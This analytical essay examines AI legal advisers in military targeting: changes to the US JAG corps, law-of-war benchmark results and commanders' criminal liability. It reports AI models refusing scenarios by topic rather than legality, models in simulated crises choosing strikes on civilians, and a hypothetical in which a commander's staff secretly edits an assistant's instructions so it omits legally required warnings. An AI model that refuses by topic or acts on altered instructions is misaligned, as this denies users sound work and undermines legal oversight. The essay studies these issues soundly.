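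These laws protect the advice better than the adviser's career. Cohen (2025), a serving officer studying law, points out that commanders strongly influence their lawyers' evaluations and often want the lawyers to get them to a "yes". Rank matters too. After the attacks of September 2001, several of the top military lawyers warned against torturing detainees, which civilian government lawyers had declared legal. West recounts that these military lawyers held two-star rank and were often too junior to attend the meetings. Congress began requiring three-star rank for their posts in 2008 and dropped the requirement in its defence act for 2017, but the posts kept the higher rank until 2025.

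### The JAG corps in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth fired the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, calling them potential "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander in chief". Accounts differ on the Navy. JURIST's *JAG Firings Spark Concerns About US Military Legal Oversight* (2025) counts its top lawyer among the dismissed, while West writes that the incumbent had retired early and an acting successor held the post. The replacements in all three services are two-star officers. Congress has since required the secretary to explain any such removal to it within five days.

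The officers who lost their jobs were in the administrative chain of command and ran the recruitment and training of the lawyers who advise on individual strikes, but did not give that advice themselves. West expects the harm to come through those lawyers, who may keep objections to themselves after seeing senior officers lose their jobs. This prediction is plausible, but self-censorship is hard to document.

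Hegseth then ordered two reviews. In March 2026 he called for a "ruthless, no-excuses review" of the services' legal offices, with reports due in 45 days and changes within six months. Olay (2026), in *Hegseth calls for assessment, alignment of DOW legal functions, operations*, quotes him as saying that commanders need "agile, independent, dead-on legal advice". Hegseth's memo assigned operational law and military justice to the judge advocates, and matters such as property and patents to civilian lawyers.

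Part of this is reasonable. Defense One's *Hegseth orders 'ruthless' review of JAGs* (2026) quotes Aaron Brynildson, a former judge advocate, who agreed that uniformed lawyers sometimes do work better suited to civilians and hoped the change would put them closer to commanders. A defence legal insider told the same outlet that the purpose was probably to shift decisions to the services' general counsels, who are political appointees. Just Security noted that by June the deadline had passed without any published results.

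The other review began with a memo of 8 May. Defense One's *Hegseth memo calls for sweeping, open-ended review of Pentagon's legal system* (2026) describes a standing panel that will issue interim reports and has no end date. Earl Matthews, the department's general counsel, convenes it. Before his confirmation, he had assured the Senate that he would respect the military lawyers' independence. According to Military Times' *Hegseth orders broad review of military legal system* (2026), Hegseth had earlier disbanded a 13-member independent panel that reported to Congress. Semblen's *Pentagon Official Discusses Forthcoming Review of Military Legal System* (2026) lists a 4 November article in which the department was still calling a review of the military legal system "forthcoming".

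In August 2025 Hegseth authorised up to 600 military lawyers to serve as temporary immigration judges. If all came from the active force, that would be about one in eight of its lawyers. The number who went is less clear. Ioanes (2026), in *Senate advances effort to investigate use of JAG officers as immigration judges*, puts the number in civilian posts, including prosecutors, at roughly 600, while Novelly (2026), in *GOP lawmakers axe provision to limit the use of JAGs*, wrote of dozens. Hegseth has himself complained that military lawyers get "stuck doing civilian side work".

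One of those prosecutors had a workload much like the major's. In February 2026 a federal judge in Minnesota held an Army lawyer in contempt because the government had failed to obey court orders. The lawyer had never practised in federal court, had received nearly 130 cases in a month, and admitted that this case had slipped "through the cracks".

Congress has been divided on the practice. In June 2026, Republican lawmakers removed a provision that would have limited it. *Congress wants answers on Pentagon's use of military lawyers in civilian jobs* (Novelly, 2026) reported that month on a bipartisan proposal for Congress's audit office to study the effect on readiness and morale. *Why It's Wrong to Involuntarily Mobilize Reserve JAGs for Immigration Cases* (Turley and Ewers, 2026) argued in July that federal law reserves compulsory call-ups for wars and national emergencies.

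The same month, Brigadier General Eric Widmar, the legal adviser to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, announced that he would retire nearly a year early, citing personal reasons (Rutledge 2026, *Senior Military Adviser to Joint Chiefs Is Retiring Earlier Than Expected*).

Steve Lepper, a retired Air Force lawyer and a critic of the administration, told Defense One that serving colleagues say nobody asks for their views on the legal opinions behind the Iran war and the strikes on boats, and that they receive finished opinions from elsewhere in the government and carry them out. This account is second-hand. If it is accurate, the advisers were available, as Article 82 requires, but their availability had no effect on those opinions.

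In the most recent change, Major General Christopher Eason, the Air Force's top lawyer, rescinded all earlier policy memos and opinions from his office, some of them 55 years old, effective 1 September 2026. Savage (2026) published the internal notice in *Top Air Force JAG Rescinds 55 Years of Legal Opinions*. Under the notice, Air Force lawyers "must not cite, rely upon, or apply" the opinions as precedent. An Air Force spokesman described the change more mildly, saying lawyers may still use the opinions as "persuasive analytical authority".

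The spokesman justified the rescission by saying that many of the opinions cite repealed rules and that the office had published none since 2021. Savage's sources add that nobody had treated them as binding. Most dealt with promotions, discharges and other personnel matters, so the rescission probably has little direct effect on targeting. But the office has removed the documents from the active legal database. An AI tool that searches that database would no longer find them, and a lawyer who relied on the tool might never learn that they had existed.

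### When the command configures its own adviser

People choose the documents an AI legal adviser searches, write the standing instructions that shape its answers, and decide who may change them. If those people work for the commander, the commander can alter the legal advice without speaking to a lawyer.

Suppose the colonel in the clinic case dislikes warnings because they give up surprise. Telling the major to leave the warning out would clearly be interference under a statute like the American one. But suppose a technician on the colonel's staff instead edits the AI assistant's instructions so that its drafts omit warnings. The major gets a draft with no warning in it, feels no pressure, and signs. A court might decide that the edit interfered with the major's advice, but the statute protects judge advocates, not AI assistants, and the major would first have to find out about the edit.

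A department's own AI system can contradict its leaders, as GenAI.mil did when a user asked about a boat strike. Wilkins reports in *Hegseth's New Pentagon AI Is Telling Military Personnel His Boat Strike Was Completely Illegal* that the chatbot called an order to kill the two survivors "unambiguously illegal" and said troops would have to disobey it. An officer would have found this harder to say, because it could have damaged their career. But the chatbot was new and may have been so blunt only because nobody had adjusted it yet, and an embarrassing answer gives leaders a reason to do so.

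Changing a body of human lawyers takes longer than giving a chatbot new instructions, which could take effect the same day. Keith Scherer, a former Air Force lawyer, told Stars and Stripes (2026) that Hegseth wants each lawyer to be a "warrior first and a lawyer second". Scherer said the corps would look different after "a few accession cycles", meaning several years of recruitment.

An armed force could transfer control of the assistant's settings from its commanders to its legal service. This would make the assistant independent of commanders, but not of whoever controls the legal service, and in the United States the defense secretary has shown that he can dismiss the people who run it. A change to a central system would also reach every headquarters at once, whereas when one lawyer gives in to pressure, a colleague may still refuse.

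## How reliable AI is on the law of war

An AI legal adviser is only useful if its answers are usually right. Its error rate also matters legally, because an inquiry judges a commander by what a reasonable person would have done with the information available at the time. A commander who knew that a tool got one answer in three wrong would struggle to defend relying on it. Relying on a tool that had been right nearly every time in realistic tests would look much more reasonable, even if it then failed in the case under investigation. The law of war sets no maximum failure rate for such tools, so test scores alone can't establish whether a commander acted reasonably, but investigators would want to see them.

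### Knowing the rules

The easiest thing to test is whether a language model can answer questions about the rules correctly. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from the Pentagon's law of war manual and ethics regulation and from a Marine Corps lesson on rules of engagement. Google's Gemini 2.0 and OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, with an average of 95.4 per cent, and the small model Mistral 7B did worst, with 81.1 per cent. Most of the models were already old when the results came out in May 2026.

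Each question has three options, so guessing would score about 33 per cent, and some questions are not hard. One describes a strike expected to kill 15 civilians. The right answer restates the proportionality rule. One wrong answer is that any civilian death makes an attack illegal, and the other is that civilians killed incidentally have no protection. Another question is about the paperwork for an admiral's financial disclosure, so the score of 95.4 per cent doesn't cover only the law of war. The models did worse on the treatment of detainees and on questions that required them to weigh competing values.

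Models also recognise openly unlawful requests. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which Mavi, Găitan and Coronado gave eight models 322 prompts that sought violations, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90 per cent of the prompts. In the clinic case, a large commercial model probably would not tell soldiers that they may shoot the wounded (Variant D). The missing warning in Variant A is a different problem because nobody asks the assistant about warnings, so it has to recognise unprompted that the rule applies.

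### Noticing that a rule applies

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI models on 136 scenarios built from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. The scenarios include human shields, cultural sites, and military targets next to protected buildings. In each one, the model acted as the tactical commander and drafted a plan. Three experts in military law turned the legal principles into checklists, which three AI models then used to score the plans.

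| Model | Legal constraints identified | Legally compliant | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.4% | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 84.1% | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.3% | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 75.4% | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.1% | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.2% | 38.5% | 0.7% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 28.7% | 35.0% | 1.5% |
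| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.4% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

The first two columns rise and fall together. Li and colleagues conclude that most violations happened because the model failed to identify a legal constraint, and few because it identified one and violated it anyway. The error in Variant A is of the first kind. Reasoning before answering raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points in the five models capable of it, and brought Claude Opus 4.6 to 94.5 per cent.

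Refusal and compliance rates rise together across the nine models, mainly because the three small models rarely refused and rarely complied, so Li and colleagues go a little too far in describing refusals as "completely decoupled" from compliance. Among the stronger models, though, the refusal rate is a poor guide to compliance. GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 and broke the law more often when it answered. The subject of a scenario seems to have affected refusals more than its legality did. The three commercial models refused the scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any of those set in the former Soviet Union, which were just as violent.

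The results in the bottom three rows of the table weaken the strongest case for an AI legal adviser, that of a platoon with no lawyer and no safe radio link using a model on a laptop. Li and colleagues ran the three small models on a gaming laptop to imitate such conditions. The models often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. Compressing Llama 3.2 3B to save memory cut its compliance from 31.0 to 7.5 per cent. The compressed model still took 17 seconds on average to reach a decision. The researchers had set a limit of five seconds, based on work on fast targeting. Two of the three small models date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better, but a buyer would need to see that tested.

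The scoring is also open to doubt, since the three AI judges were among the nine models tested. On a sample of 27 scenarios, two of them agreed with the human experts 25 times and the third 23 times. Their error rates, roughly 7 to 15 per cent, are about as large as the failure rate of the best model. Taking a majority vote should help, but the 3.5-point gap between first and second place may still be due to scoring errors. The gap between the large models and the small ones is far too wide for such errors to explain.

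### Eighty wrong answers in a thousand

Suppose 92 per cent of an AI legal adviser's assessments are right. A major who signs 40 of them in a shift would sign about three wrong ones, on average.

The 92 per cent in WARBENCH is slightly different, because Li and colleagues counted legal constraints rather than whole plans. If each of the 1,000 assessments involved three constraints, there would be 240 errors among 3,000 constraints. At best, the errors would fall three to an assessment and affect 80 assessments. At worst, each would fall in a different assessment and affect 240. If the errors were independent, about 221 assessments would contain at least one, which is 1,000 × (1 − 0.92³).

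None of these figures is a count of unlawful strikes. A lawyer may catch some of the errors, a commander may drop the target for other reasons, and a badly reasoned assessment can still reach the right result. Li and colleagues also chose scenarios that pose a legal dilemma, whereas many real targets, such as a radar station in a desert, pose none. But the models in the main test had a full and accurate description of the situation, which real staff seldom have. The error rate in the field could therefore be lower than 8 per cent or much higher.

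An average accuracy rate can also hide errors concentrated in one kind of target. If 80 of the 1,000 targets were medical sites, and the tool left out the warning for all of them but assessed the rest correctly, it would still be right 92 per cent of the time. A senior lawyer who checked 20 of the assessments at random would have nearly a one in five chance of finding no errors. Tired human lawyers miss things too, but if 25 of them divided up the 1,000 assessments, they would be unlikely to all miss the same thing.

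Li and colleagues did not test human lawyers on the WARBENCH scenarios, so their results don't show whether 92 per cent is better or worse than the major would have done.

### Simulated wars

The most alarming figures come from *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) and are easy to misread. Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises, 30 for each of three models. In each run, six copies of one model each played a country for 14 turns, choosing up to three actions per turn from a list of 30. Five of the actions were attacks on civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp.

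At least one country attacked a civilian target in 16.7 per cent of the runs with Gemini 2.5, about a third of those with GPT-4o, and 66.7 per cent of those with Llama 3.1. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 attacks on civilian targets per run, about 1.4 per cent of the 252 actions possible. That is still a bad result, because there should be no such attacks. The average number of civilian deaths expected from a strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from 16.5 in the early turns of a crisis to 27.7 in the late turns.

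Drinkall points out that half of the available options were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, and that the study has no human baseline. The models also played governments rather than legal advisers, and all three are now old. The study is better evidence that models differ from one another than of how any current model would behave.

Evidence on the newest models is limited. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) found in November that many of them marked the Minab school in satellite images as a target, but the company did not test compliance with the law of war or targeting accuracy.

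### Tests of legal research

AI is better studied in civilian legal research, where it has been compared with human lawyers. Vals AI's *VLAIR*, published in October 2025, compared three legal research products and ChatGPT with a group of American lawyers working without AI, using 200 questions on US law. Other lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who had written them. The AI products scored between 74 and 78 per cent, and the lawyers scored 69 per cent.

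This result favours the software, with some qualifications. Suppliers could withdraw their product before publication, which may have removed weak performers. The lawyers gave shorter answers, which lost marks when they left out something in the model answer, but the lawyers scored zero less often. Scores fell by 14 points on average on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, although ChatGPT's did not. Military coalitions often face such questions because their members have ratified different treaties.

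Earlier results were worse. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) found that specialised legal tools gave false or unsupported answers to at least one question in six. The problem persists in newer models. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that in one test of citation checking, the error rate did not fall steadily across model generations. It also notes that the few existing studies each cover particular tools and tasks.

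Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI errors of this sort, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 of the matters, someone had cited a real authority for a claim it does not support. Those errors are harder to spot than an invented case because the authority exists. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) therefore proposes testing whether the authority supports the claim in the right jurisdiction and on the right date. For instance, Article 13 of Additional Protocol I is real, but an American lawyer could not cite it as a treaty rule that binds the United States.

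Demir's own experiment tested what models do when the right answer is missing. He gave them passages from American court opinions and asked which of several holdings the court had cited. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, he removed the correct holding and made "none of these" the right answer. Six generative models picked a wrong holding in 38 to 86 per cent of those questions. They were cheaper models on low reasoning settings, so the best ones might do better. Demir also tested four models that give a probability for each option instead of writing text, and they picked a wrong holding 30 to 61 per cent of the time. The most cautious of the four answered "none of these" to 26 per cent of the questions that did have a correct holding.

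A military legal library will be missing some documents. If a tool searches for a legal opinion that the Air Force has withdrawn, for example, it may return the closest match instead.

### What the scores leave out

Every score depends on an answer key. Six large law firms helped to write the key for *VLAIR*, and AI models drafted the ARMOR questions from official texts before people checked them. A key has the same gaps as its source. For example, the legal appendix to the 2018 American targeting doctrine omits the warning from its passage on medical facilities. Under a key based on that appendix, the faulty draft in Variant A would get full marks.

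Public tests also can't include the rules of engagement for a current operation, which are usually classified and may be stricter than the law. A model that scores well on the law of war could still approve a strike that the commander's orders forbid.

Missing and false facts are another problem. Li and colleagues deleted part of the information in their scenarios or replaced it with contradictory reports. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.84 for tactical quality with the full information, 0.74 with 40 per cent deleted, and 0.48 with 40 per cent contradictory. The models tended to choose one report and ignore the conflict. The score covers choices such as targets and timing, not legality, so it doesn't show how much legal advice would suffer. But a legal assessment uses the same facts, and in Variant B a single outdated record was enough to ruin it.

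The user can also introduce the error. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), which is about people who go to court without a lawyer, warns that a model may accept a user's mistaken legal premise and build on it. The colonel might type, "The clinic lost its protection when the rockets arrived, so which bomb should we use?" The premise leaves out the warning, and the question invites an answer about bombs. Test questions usually come from people who have no preferred answer. Shoker and Dorsey complain more broadly that companies test their models in static conditions that reveal little about their use under time pressure and inside a military hierarchy.

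### Faster is not the same as right

The Pentagon says its new tools cut the time needed in one exercise by 97 per cent. If that held up elsewhere, a check of civilian surroundings that took 100 minutes would take three, but the figure does not measure how many schools the check missed. If staff used the saved time to check more sites and the error rate per site stayed the same, they would check 33 times as many sites and make 33 times as many mistakes.

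They could also spend the time differently. Shoker and Dorsey note that nobody has independently verified the claim, but argue that when technology makes further precautions feasible, the law may expect more of the armed force that has it. On that view, a staff that saved 97 minutes would find it harder to justify not spending five of them phoning the analyst. Fewer people may be available to make the call, because the Pentagon's centre for civilian protection shrank from about 40 staff to nine during 2025.

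### Proportionality

Disproportionate force was the most common violation in WARBENCH, at 38 per cent of the total. It is also the hardest for a benchmark to measure, because there is no agreement on how many civilian deaths a given military advantage justifies.

Some scholars of the law of war go further and argue that software cannot make this assessment at all, however high it scores. They give three reasons. First, machine learning evaluates a new case by its resemblance to past ones, whereas the law requires the commander to judge each attack in its own circumstances. Second, expected deaths and military advantage have no common unit, so weighing them takes judgment, and the legal standard is that of a reasonable commander with training and experience of war. Third, the weighing involves a moral view of the value of human life, which a system that cannot die or grieve does not have.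 If these scholars are right, a system's verdict of "proportionate" is not a legal assessment, and whether machines comply better than people is the wrong question, because the law requires a certain quality of decision as well as a good result.

The first part is dated because it fits a system that sorts targets by statistical pattern better than it fits a language model, which can discuss the particular clinic, its patients and its rockets. The other two parts do not depend on how good the technology is.

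One reply is that human judgment is flawed too. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The judges were more lenient when the case file portrayed the defendant sympathetically, although the portrayal had no legal relevance. GPT-4o ignored it and followed precedent, as law students had done. Posner and Saran leave open whether this makes GPT-4o a better or worse judge.

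Their experiment is good evidence against assuming that experienced people apply the law more consistently than software. It is weaker evidence about proportionality, because the appeal had a precedent to follow, unlike the colonel's decision. It also does not rebut the claim that a person has to do the weighing. Two reasonable commanders may disagree about the clinic and both act lawfully, but each must have compared the expected deaths with the value of destroying the rockets. An AI system can estimate the deaths or point out a consideration that the staff have missed. But if the colonel reads the word "proportionate" on a screen and approves the strike without making the comparison, the colonel has not made the assessment that the law requires of a commander, even if the strike is in fact proportionate.

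## When a commander relies on wrong advice, or ignores right advice

A colonel who approves a strike because the word "proportionate" appeared on a screen has neglected a duty. Whether the colonel has also committed a crime is a separate question, and the answer is usually no. It turns on direct liability, which is a person's criminal liability for what they did or ordered themselves. (Liability for crimes committed by subordinates follows other rules.)

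### Mistakes of fact and mistakes of law

Advice can mislead a commander about the facts or the law, and criminal courts treat the two kinds of mistake very differently. In Variant B of the clinic case, the colonel believes the building is empty, which is a mistake of fact. Suppose instead that the colonel can see wounded fighters lying outside, and the assistant answers that troops may shoot them until they formally surrender. A colonel who believes this makes a mistake of law.

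The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), treats mistakes of fact differently from mistakes of law. Under Article 30, a conviction normally requires intent and knowledge. The accused must have meant to cause the harm or known that it would happen "in the ordinary course of events", which the court's judges have read as something close to certainty. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excuses the accused if it removes that intent or knowledge. For example, a colonel who attacks a building he thinks is empty doesn't mean to kill the patients inside. But a mistake about whether a type of conduct is a crime is not an excuse. If a colonel has wounded people shot because of bad legal advice, he still knows they are wounded and means to kill them, and the prosecutor doesn't have to prove he knew it was a crime.

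A commander who relied on wrong advice may avoid prison if the error was about a fact about a building, but almost never if it was about a rule. An AI legal adviser can make both kinds of error. A commander who saw only its verdict, such as "lawful target", can't tell a court whether the model used an outdated record or misread Article 13 of Additional Protocol I.

Under Article 32, a mistake of law excuses only if it removes the mental element of the crime. This matters most for proportionality. The ICC can convict someone of a disproportionate attack only if they knew that the civilian harm would be "clearly excessive". A footnote in the court's Elements of Crimes, the document that breaks each crime into its parts, adds that the accused must have made that value judgement personally. A colonel who left the weighing to software never judged the harm to be excessive, so the same omission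 that breaches the duty to weigh also makes the colonel harder to convict. But under the footnote, judges must test the accused's judgement against the information they had, so a colonel who expected 200 deaths from an attack on one rocket launcher couldn't use reliance on the software as a defence.

The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined the ICC, and their courts apply national law. Most national systems make the same distinction between mistakes of fact and mistakes of law, though they differ on how much a mistake of law can excuse.

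### Honest and reasonable mistakes

Lothar Rendulic, a German general, retreated through northern Norway in the autumn of 1944. He expected the Soviet army to pursue him, so his troops burned the towns and drove out the inhabitants. The pursuit did not come. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on this charge, though it convicted him of other crimes. The judges had evidence that the destruction served no military need, but they considered the situation "as it appeared to the defendant at the time". Their reasoning protects only a commander who gave some thought to "all the factors and existing possibilities" before deciding.

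Stanislav Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb forces that shelled and sniped at the people of Sarajevo from 1992 to 1994. When the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted him in 2003, its judges asked what a "reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator" could have expected after making reasonable use of the available information. They also held that recklessness is enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but negligence is not. Recklessness is easier to prove than the near certainty that the ICC requires.

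Lawyers call the combined test the "reasonable commander" test. A commander can meet it despite a wrong belief if a sensible officer could have held the same belief. But in the phrase "reasonable use of the information available", the available information includes what the commander had at hand and didn't look at.

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I also requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian or specially protected. Many states define "feasible" as what is practicable in the circumstances, including military considerations. If a mortar is firing at a patrol, there may be time only for a look through binoculars. If the target is a building on a list drawn up a month before the war, a new satellite image and a phone call are both feasible.

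In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency, and the military's databases still listed the embassy at its old address. A committee that reviewed the NATO campaign for the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor thought it "inappropriate to attempt to assign criminal responsibility" to senior leaders, because another agency had given them wrong information. It also cleared the aircrew. If an AI system is treated like that other agency, this is about the best precedent the colonel in Variant B could hope for. The CIA did hold some of its own staff responsible outside the criminal courts, dismissing one officer and disciplining six more.

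In September 2009, Georg Klein, a German colonel, had American jets bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had hijacked near Kunduz, Afghanistan. Dozens of civilians who had come for the fuel were among the dead. Klein had relied heavily on one informant and repeatedly asked him whether any civilians were there. German federal prosecutors closed the case in 2010 because Klein had believed that everyone at the tankers was an insurgent.

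Asking again helped Klein, but it would help less with an AI assistant. An informant may learn something new between calls, whereas an assistant connected to one old record will give the same answer seven times.

A tool's known error rate affects whether it was reasonable to rely on it. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025) therefore recommends that Danish commanders receive enough information about a system's training, testing and risks to meet the standard the law sets for them. A commander who has read the test results can no longer claim not to have known where the tool performed badly.

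### Unlawful strikes that are not crimes

On 3 October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières, also in Kunduz, and killed 42 people. The military's investigation found that some of its personnel had broken the law of war and the rules of engagement. It did not find a war crime, because none of them knew the building was a hospital. Sixteen service members received administrative measures, such as reprimands, and none was tried.

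The outcome angered many people, but it follows from how the law is structured. The law of war contains far more duties than crimes. A commander who fails to verify a target or give a warning breaks the law, but neither failure is on the ICC's list of war crimes. A strike with excessive civilian harm is on the list only if the excess was clear and the attacker knew of it. Much of what an AI legal adviser could get wrong therefore falls outside international criminal law, just as it would if a human lawyer made the same mistake.

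In Variant A, for example, the colonel knows all the relevant facts: the clinic is working, there are rockets in it, and nobody has warned the staff. The mistake is purely one of law, so the draft and the major's signature are no excuse. But there may be no ICC crime to excuse, because the crime of attacking hospitals does not cover those that have become military objectives, and the rockets have probably made the clinic one. A prosecutor could argue that the clinic remains off limits until a warning has been given and ignored. If that argument fails, the ICC has no crime with which to charge anybody, even though the colonel has broken the law and patients have died.

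National military codes fill some of this gap. Under the American code, neglect is enough for dereliction of duty, and culpable negligence, a serious lack of care, is enough for involuntary manslaughter. A colonel who ignored obvious signs that a draft was unreliable could face such a charge. American authorities have seldom used these offences over air strikes. In 2002 an American pilot bombed Canadian soldiers near Kandahar, killing four. The Air Force first charged him with manslaughter, but eventually found him guilty of dereliction without a trial and fined him about $5,700.

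### What the law allows for reliance on advice

In an American court-martial, a lawyer's approval protects an officer less than many officers probably assume. The rules provide that a mistake of law "ordinarily is not a defense", and the official commentary adds that reliance on a lawyer's advice "is not, of itself, a defense". The commentary is more favourable to people who rely on a pronouncement by an authorised public official or agency, and gives the example of a soldier who claims benefits after the official in charge of them wrongly confirms that the soldier is entitled to them.

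Obedience to orders is a separate defence. It fails if the accused knew that the order was unlawful, or if "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. Similarly, Article 33 of the Rome Statute allows the defence only if the accused was legally obliged to obey the order and did not know it was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful.

American federal courts recognise an advice-of-counsel defence, but its conditions are strict. The accused must have consulted a lawyer in good faith before acting, told the lawyer all the material facts they knew, and then followed the advice. The defence helps mainly against charges such as fraud, where the prosecutor must prove that the accused had a particular purpose or knew they were doing wrong. Murder charges do not usually require such proof. In 2005, Congress gave more protection to Americans who had interrogated suspected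 terrorists using officially approved methods. If they are prosecuted, "good faith reliance on advice of counsel should be an important factor" in deciding whether they ought to have known that the methods were unlawful. Congress has not given officers who approve strikes as much protection.

German law is the most forgiving of the three. Under section 17 of the criminal code, a person who did not realise that an act was wrong, and could not have avoided the mistake, is not guilty. If the mistake was avoidable, the court may reduce the sentence. The courts expect people in doubt to ask someone competent and impartial who will take responsibility for the answer. They disregard an opinion that was visibly superficial, or that the accused obtained only to avoid blame.

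None of these rules mentions AI. Applied to an assistant's wrong statement of the law, they would probably work out like this:

| Rule | The assistant answers the commander directly | A lawyer passes the answer on |
|---|---|---|
| Rome Statute, mistake of law | No excuse, unless it removes the mental element | The same |
| Obedience to orders | No, because software has no rank | No, because lawyers advise and do not command |
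| US reliance on an official or agency | Arguable, if the armed force issued the tool to settle such questions | Doubtful, because the commentary treats lawyers less favourably than officials |
| US advice of counsel | No, because the assistant is not a lawyer | Possibly, but only for some crimes |
| German unavoidable mistake | Probably not | Possibly, if the lawyer really examined the question |

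The case in the third row is the least settled. Suppose a defence ministry gives every officer a chatbot loaded with official manuals and urges them to use it. An officer might then argue that its answers are the ministry's own statements. A Canadian tribunal accepted a similar argument in a civilian case in 2024, when it held Air Canada liable for false fare information that its chatbot had given a passenger. But that case involved only a few hundred dollars, and a criminal court would want a stronger reason to excuse a killing. It would probably look for an official with authority over the question who had endorsed that particular answer.

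When a lawyer signs off on the AI's advice, whether the commander can rely on it depends on what the commander knew about the lawyer's work. A German colonel who believed that the major had studied the clinic for an afternoon could rely on the signature. A colonel who knew that the major was signing 40 assessments a shift, all drafted by software, would be relying on a visibly superficial opinion. That knowledge would also weaken a claim of good faith under the advice-of-counsel defence. Commanders are therefore better protected if they know little about how the lawyer works, which gives them a bad incentive not to ask.

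### Right advice ignored

In Variant C the assistant answers correctly that the troops may not fire on the wounded, and the colonel orders them to fire. This is the easiest variant to judge, because the colonel knew that the fighters were wounded and ordered their deaths, and would be guilty of a war crime even without the assistant. The soldiers who obey have no defence either, because an order to shoot the wounded is manifestly unlawful. The correct answer has only a small effect. It rules out any claim of an honest mistake and could well lengthen the colonel's sentence.

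The best-known correct answer from a military chatbot dates from December 2025, when the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil. Three months earlier, on 2 September, American forces had fired on a boat in the Caribbean that they suspected of carrying drugs, then killed two survivors with a second strike. Wilkins recounts that minutes after the platform went live, someone asked it about a hypothetical commander who orders the same two strikes, the second "to blow up the survivors". The chatbot condemned the order to kill the survivors and replied that several of the commander's actions clearly violated Pentagon policy and the law of war.

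The evidence for the exchange is a screenshot that an anonymous user posted on Reddit. Straight Arrow News, an American outlet, then found a military source with access to the platform who had asked a similar question and received a similar answer. That makes the story credible but doesn't prove that the screenshot is authentic.

It was not a hard question. Above the Law points out that the rules are simple by design, since the lowest-ranked soldier has to be able to follow them. The Pentagon's own law of war manual uses firing on the shipwrecked as its example of a clearly illegal order, so the model, a version of Google's Gemini, may have done little more than repeat a textbook case. The user also settled the disputed fact in the prompt. The White House maintained that the admiral in charge had ordered the second strike to destroy the boat. A prompt written by the admiral's staff would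 have mentioned the wreck and its cargo, and might have produced a much vaguer reply. (Many lawyers outside the government deny that there was any armed conflict with drug smugglers. If they are right, the first missile was unlawful too.)

The chatbot's answer can't have warned the officers who carried out the September strike, because it came three months too late. If a commander describes a planned strike beforehand and reads that it would be illegal, the warning adds little to the commander's own liability on a point of law, since ignorance of the law is no excuse. Such a warning matters more for a subordinate. If a pilot asks the chatbot about an order, reads that it is unlawful and obeys anyway, the prosecutor can use the exchange as evidence that the pilot knew the order was unlawful.

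The strength of that evidence depends on how often the tool gives warnings. Suppose an assistant marks 300 of 1,000 proposed strikes as possibly unlawful, and those 300 include all 20 that really are. A marked strike then has a one in fifteen chance of being unlawful. That is too low to count as knowledge, and under the Rome Statute it would come nowhere near proving intent. But it is more than three times the average risk, so a commander who can have a lawyer look at the target again has a good reason to do it. A commander who does so and then overrules the assistant has behaved properly, even if the assistant turns out to have been right. A commander who dismisses the warning only because the tool gives so many may find that investigators don't accept that reason.

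Warnings about facts matter more than warnings about law. If the assistant in Variant B had added that its record of the clinic was four years old, the colonel's belief that the building was empty would have been much harder to call reasonable.

### Whether investigators can read the conversation

A commander's conversations with a lawyer are often privileged, meaning that a court can't force either of them to reveal what was said, but conversations with a chatbot generally aren't. In *United States v. Heppner*, a fraud case, the defendant had used Claude to work on his defence and sent the results to his lawyers. Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled in February 2026 that prosecutors could read the results because Claude is not a lawyer, the provider's terms allowed the company to disclose conversations, and the defendant had used Claude on his own initiative. Rakoff left open that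 he might have ruled differently if a lawyer had directed the defendant to use it.

The same month, a magistrate judge in Michigan reached the opposite result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, allowing a plaintiff without a lawyer to withhold her ChatGPT exchanges from the other side. The judge applied a different rule, which protects material that people prepare for a lawsuit, and reasoned that the chatbot was a tool, so using it did not disclose anything to another person. Because the two decisions rest on different rules, they conflict less than they seem to, and neither helps the colonel much. Asking an assistant before a strike whether the strike is legal is not preparation for a lawsuit, and the assistant, like Claude in the first case, is not a lawyer.

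The major has a better claim to privilege. A lawyer who uses software to prepare advice for a client can argue that the prompts and drafts are part of that advice. But a judge advocate's client is normally the armed service, so the privilege would belong to the service, not the colonel. The service could release the exchange to prosecutors over the colonel's objection, or withhold it when the colonel wanted to show a court what the lawyer had advised. Much of the material would be classified in any case.

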